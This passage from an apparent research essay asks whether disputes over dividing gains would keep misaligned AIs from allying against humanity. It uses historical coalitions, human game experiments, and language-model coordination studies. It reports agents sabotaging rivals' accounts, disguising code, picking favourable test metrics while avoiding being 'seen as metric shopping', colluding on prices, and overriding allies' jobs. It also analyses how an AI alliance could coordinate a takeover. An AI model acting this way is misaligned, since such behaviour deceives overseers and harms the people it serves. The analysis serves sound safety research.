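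All 26 coalitions won their wars, so the count omits allies who fell out before they could win. The First Coalition against revolutionary France is one example. Prussia and Austria were fighting France together in January 1793, when Prussia and Russia agreed to take large parts of Poland and left Austria out. A Polish uprising the next year drew Prussian troops east. In January 1795, Austria and Russia secretly agreed how to divide the rest of Poland. Prussia made a separate peace with France that April, and France promised to compensate Prussia if France kept the Prussian lands west of the Rhine. Austria fought on until 1797, then made peace after a series of defeats.

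Prussia was also short of money, so the quarrel over Poland was only part of the reason it left. Still, the dispute over spoils helped France, the intended victim, survive, and France won over one of its attackers with an offer. The allies were arguing over Polish territory rather than French. Two AIs might likewise fall out over something they could seize immediately, such as a rival company's computers, long before they had a universe to divide.

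A reliable estimate of how often disputes prevent a joint victory would have to include both alliances like this one and alliances that never formed, many of which would have left no record. Before 1912, the Balkan states would have counted as an alliance that never formed.

### The colonial comparison

Daniel Kokotajlo has compared AIs to the European colonial powers, which constantly fought one another but still divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American who expects the laws that keep the peace among Europeans to protect his people too, once they register as a nation and sign treaties. That person would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects humans to be similarly surprised by AIs that have different designs and goals and may even be fighting each other.

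Kokotajlo sees this as part of a longer pattern in which the weaker side underestimates how well the stronger side can cooperate. A tiger that attacks one hunter-gatherer doesn't expect the rest of the band to risk their lives fighting back, and hunter-gatherers who raid a village don't expect an army of farmers from many other villages. He is much less confident about his further guess that wars between AIs might be fairly bloodless because the losing side would quickly give in and keep a little influence.

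The Boxer Rebellion, one of his examples, fits the pattern well. In 1900, eight powers sent troops to China, including rivals such as Russia and Japan. After they won, they agreed to split a huge indemnity, of which Russia got about 29 percent and Germany about 20. Russia and Japan were at war by 1904, but China had already signed the settlement.

Another of his examples, the Opium Wars, is less useful for judging disputes over division. Britain and France fought together in the second one, but much of what they wanted was the right to trade, and the treaties extended any privilege China granted one foreign power to several others. One country's gain therefore didn't have to come out of another's share, whereas it would for two AIs that both want every galaxy.

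Local peoples also sometimes played the Europeans off against each other. The Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) kept their independence for decades in the 18th century by balancing between the French and the British. Siam avoided colonization partly because Britain and France preferred to keep a buffer between their empires. Ethiopia bought European weapons that helped it defeat Italy in 1896. So rifts between stronger powers can help a weaker one, even when it could not defeat any of them alone.

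Their success had limits. The Haudenosaunee lost much of their leverage when Britain drove France out of most of North America in 1763, and Siam had to give territory to both Britain and France. A weaker party can play two rivals off against each other only while both are present and each wants something from it. Humans could lose their leverage over AIs in the same way.

Many colonial powers could also conquer territory alone, so they often needed only to stay out of each other's way. If no AI can defeat humanity by itself, A and B would have to work together. The stakes were also lower for the colonial powers. When Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, France backed down and remained a great power. An AI that gives up its claim to the universe may have nothing comparable to fall back on, so a dispute between AIs may be harder to settle by having one side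 back down.

The Balkan comparison has different weaknesses. Austria-Hungary and Italy deprived the victors of Albania and upset their bargain, but there might be no outside power able to do this to victorious AIs. The Balkan allies' arbitrator was an emperor with his own interests who couldn't easily make either side obey him, whereas a joint successor could enforce its decisions. If the AIs also agreed on how it should divide unforeseen gains, they could avoid the breakdown that followed when the allies won Thrace and lost Albania.

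In both comparisons, the attackers could also prepare more freely than closely watched AIs could. In the fall of 1911, the prime ministers of Serbia and Bulgaria agreed the basis for their alliance during a three-hour secret meeting on a night train. Definite news of the League didn't reach other European capitals until the eve of war. Today, humans can read the messages of many of the AIs they build and can switch those AIs off, whereas the Ottomans had no such control over the League. Humans could use the time before an attack to find a plot or make the AIs a better offer.

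## Experiments with people and language models in games of disputed division

Alliances that never formed leave few records, but in an experiment researchers can count every failure to agree and often see its cause. The cause matters for predicting whether disputes would stop misaligned AIs from working together. Later models may succeed where current ones fail for lack of skill, but more skill may not be enough if they fail because each wants the larger share or neither trusts the other.

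Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, which occurs between agents that share a goal, from conflict, which occurs between agents that do not, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate in ways that others would want to prevent. In these terms, an alliance of AIs against humans would be collusion, and if a dispute over shares stopped the alliance, that dispute would be conflict.

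### People who want different outcomes

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had pairs of people play the Bach or Stravinsky game. Some pairs couldn't communicate. In others, one or both players could first announce a plan, which they were free to abandon. The same team later ran a similar experiment with a Stag Hunt. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reports how often the players reached a good outcome.

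| Announcements before play | Bach or Stravinsky: players match | Stag Hunt: both hunt the stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | Almost never |
| One player | 95% | 53% |
| Both players, one round | 55% | 90% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% | |

In the Stag Hunt, both players want the same outcome, but each may doubt that the other will take the risk. When both said they would hunt the stag, they usually did. A round of announcements from both sides helped much less in the Bach or Stravinsky game, where both players want to match but each gains more from a different match.

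Two AIs that can put off dividing the gains face something like the Stag Hunt, in which a simple exchange of assurances was enough for 90 percent of pairs to cooperate. If they have to settle the division first, they are in the position of the players who still failed 45 percent of the time after the same amount of talk.

Letting only one player speak nearly solved the problem of division, because the pair almost always chose the speaker's favorite option. The listener accepted the smaller payoff because the alternative was nothing. But the researchers decided who could speak. Two misaligned AIs would each want to be the speaker, and if both made announcements, they would be playing the version in which people matched only 55 percent of the time.

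The economist Joseph Farrell had worked out why talk from both sides helps so little. In his model, the players choose their announcements at random and carry out the first pair that matches. If no pair matches, they choose their actions at random.

In the two-plan game, where the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, each AI expects 0.21 if a single round of announcements fails. Let p be the probability that each AI announces its favorite plan. An AI then expects 0.7(1 − p) + 0.21p from announcing its favorite and 0.3p + 0.21(1 − p) from announcing the other plan. These are equal when p is about 0.84, so the announcements match 26 percent of the time. Some of the other pairs match later by luck, bringing the total to 57 percent.

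Three rounds of talk raise the chance of matching only to 60 percent, and further rounds add almost nothing, because an AI that expects another chance to talk has less reason to concede now. The remaining 40 percent chance of failure is the same as in the standoff where each AI waits for the other to give in. AIs that tossed fair coins and accepted the results would match within three rounds 88 percent of the time. People who talked for three rounds matched 63 percent of the time, so they behaved more like Farrell's bargainers than like coin tossers, though the exact predictions depend on the payoffs.

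Assurances also work less well when a player would gain from being believed even if it were lying. Crawford describes a version of the Stag Hunt by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which each player did better if the other hunted the stag, whatever they planned to do themselves. People promised to hunt the stag just as often as before, but their partners found the promise far less credible. Misaligned AIs could have the same problem. If one AI, A, would benefit if another, B, attacked alone and humans then switched B off, A would promise to join the attack whether or not it meant to, so B would learn very little from the promise.

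A public signal can replace talk, but people may reject one that favors somebody. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, players couldn't communicate but received a public suggestion about what to do. When it pointed to one of three equally good and fair outcomes, they coordinated 98 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent without a suggestion. When it pointed to an unfair outcome, they coordinated only 16 percent of the time. The shared coin in the two-plan game could fail for the same reason, since either result gives one AI the smaller share. For it to work, the AIs would have to judge the coin by its odds rather than by how it landed.

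Private information may be less of an obstacle than bargaining theory suggests. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the game in which players had private information about their own payoffs. About 80 percent of reports were truthful, but players still earned more when only one of them could speak.

People in such experiments usually play for small sums, and someone who accepts less in one game can hope to do better in the next. An AI that accepts a small share of the universe has no later game in which to make up for it, so it might hold out longer, but it would also lose far more if the talks failed.

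### Language models in the same game

Earlier language models played the Bach or Stravinsky game poorly. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options, although this would have given each player its favorite half the time. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a significant improvement from this kind of prompt, which also made human partners more likely to think they were playing a person. The prompt didn't change the payoffs, so GPT-4's trouble was at least partly a lack of skill.

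In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen newer models a harder test. Two copies of the same model played a game once, without communicating, each knowing that the other was a copy. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of the worst symmetric equilibrium, which in this game is both players choosing at random.

Gemini 3.5 Flash got a perfect score in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna also did well in most of them, but scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in three, including Bach or Stravinsky. Gemma 4 e4B, a small open-weight model, scored −0.88 in that game. In Sinishaw and colleagues' example, players who match get 3 and 2, and players who choose at random match 48 percent of the time. With those payoffs, a score of 0.47 would mean matching 72 percent of the time, and −0.88 would mean matching only 6 percent.

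Copies can fail to coordinate even when they don't disagree about anything. In another game, the players only had to choose different options and didn't care who chose which. Several models scored below −0.5 because the two copies kept making the same choice. They failed because they lacked a way to take different roles, not because they were greedy. The two frontier models did better than the random equilibrium in almost every type of game, so this weakness may be disappearing.

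Sinishaw and colleagues also put copies of the eleven open-weight models into two teams of two or three, and these larger groups had more trouble. With three options to choose from, nearly all the models did worse than the equilibrium, even in a game where both teams gained by making similar choices. The researchers left out the two frontier models because of the cost, so we don't know whether those models have the same difficulty.

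*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The tests included six coordination games, two of them versions of the Bach or Stravinsky game with payoffs of 10 and 7. Each model's average coordination rate across the six games was between 62 and 85 percent. The models usually played ten rounds and could see what had happened in earlier ones, an advantage that AIs planning a single attack would not have.

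### Dividing a fixed sum

Affonso also had models divide 100 tokens. Each player made a demand without seeing the other's, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. The siblings with the inherited house face the same problem. The models' demands were strikingly low. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 tokens on average. If two players each demand 41, both get what they demanded, but 18 tokens go unclaimed. When different models bargained with each other, their average demands mostly fell between 32 and 51 tokens. Models that cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less.

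*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar restraint in a game where two players claim items without talking and lose if they both claim the same one. Two open-weight models from OpenAI earned high payoffs for both sides, and the larger, GPT-oss-120B, was especially good at avoiding contested claims. It kept its advantage even when researchers told the models to be greedy. Longer reasoning did not improve the results.

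Developers train such models to be helpful and considerate, which may explain why the models ask for so little. A misaligned AI might keep this habit, but one that wanted the whole universe for its own project would have less reason to settle for 41 percent of it.

Models differ much more in how they treat a partner who can't retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth. It never cooperated in the tenth, when the other player could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

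An alliance against humans would reach its last round when it won. A partner that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would seem reliable until then, and A might not foresee the betrayal, just as the weakest players in Jandoc's experiment often didn't.

A also couldn't judge B by how earlier versions of B had behaved. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent over four generations. The figures for the strongest models are rough, because Affonso tested them only against simple fixed strategies and ran each test once.

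Similarity doesn't always help either. When Anthropic let agents talk during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

### Colluding sellers and feuding programmers

When the division is obvious, AI agents can collude quickly. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each tried to maximize its own profit and all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

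These sellers had little to argue about because they all had the same costs, so charging the same price was a natural way to share the profits. They could also see from the public list whether anyone had undercut the others. A and B would have no such obvious way to divide the gains if one had more computing power and the other had better access to weapons. The market also lacked an opponent like humanity. The sellers gained at their customers' expense, but customers who only look for the lowest price don't investigate sellers or switch them off.

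The copies that Anthropic told to rewrite one program in different languages had more to fight over, since only one version could be in use. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. They fought partly out of mistrust, since every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Many of the fights ended after the agents realized that their instructions conflicted, though this didn't settle which language to use.

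In several runs, copies of Claude Mythos 5 settled this question with a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent using the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others agreed to the contest, lost, and gave up their assignments.

The contest favored one agent, but the others didn't get stuck in the endless argument over procedures that Torges describes. This is good evidence that capable models can resolve an all-or-nothing dispute by themselves. However, the losers gave up only a task that a user had assigned them, whereas a misaligned AI that lost such a contest would have to give up what it wanted most, and it might refuse to accept the result.

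Some of the truces also came after one agent had already won. Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview sometimes locked the other agents out, then restored their access and made peace. A misaligned AI that had locked out its rivals would have much less reason to let them back in.

Anthropic also found failures among agents with no conflicting goals when it had groups of up to 80 build a fantasy game together. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of these proposals were ever resolved. Newer models completed most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly because each agent kept to its own files, much as each Balkan army kept to its own front. The newer models had largely overcome the older ones' lack of skill at working together, but their games were still bad.

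### When each person has a separate agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied milder disagreements. It compared one agent that served a whole group of people with a team in which each person had a separate agent. The study used five models and 77 scenarios, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The separate agents produced worse results for the group than the single agent did in all four settings, even when they could talk to each other.

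The table shows Claude Opus 5's results in three of the settings. For the computing budget and the release queue, the figures are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they show how often the agents booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient who had to move.

| What people shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the strongest remedy |
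|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Software release queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Many of these failures came from a lack of skill. In the clinic, callers sometimes gave the facts about a patient over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 agents missed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents mostly booked a later day to avoid moving another patient's appointment. They did better than a single agent once the researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on what they heard from relatives and book before ending the call.

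In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time when ordering. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases, Opus 5 agents honored the request in 46 percent of ordinary reruns and in 73 percent of reruns where the software made them read their messages before ordering. Making agents read their messages would not so easily settle a dispute over who should get what.

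The computing budget and the release queue did involve a problem of division, because there wasn't room for everyone's work. In the queue, a single agent put the more valuable of two changes first at least 97 percent of the time, while teams did so only 19 to 49 percent of the time. Opus 5 teams did much better when the researchers told them the release manager's order of priority. That ranking in effect settled the division for them, and misaligned AIs would have no manager whose ranking they all accepted.

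When agents shared a computing budget, some took what they needed without consent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs this way about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so infighting doesn't necessarily make a group of AIs less effective. An AI that overrides its allies might even help the alliance succeed, though its allies would then have more reason to fear what it would do after the victory.

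Large teams had a different problem, because most of their members did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. An alliance of twenty AIs that needed every member to act could fail in this way even if they had agreed on their shares.

Adding a leader improved the results of Claude teams of every size, even when the leader could only give advice. The leader had no jobs of its own, so it had nothing to gain by favoring one agent over another. Misaligned AIs that wanted such a leader would have to build one, because each of them would have a stake in the division.
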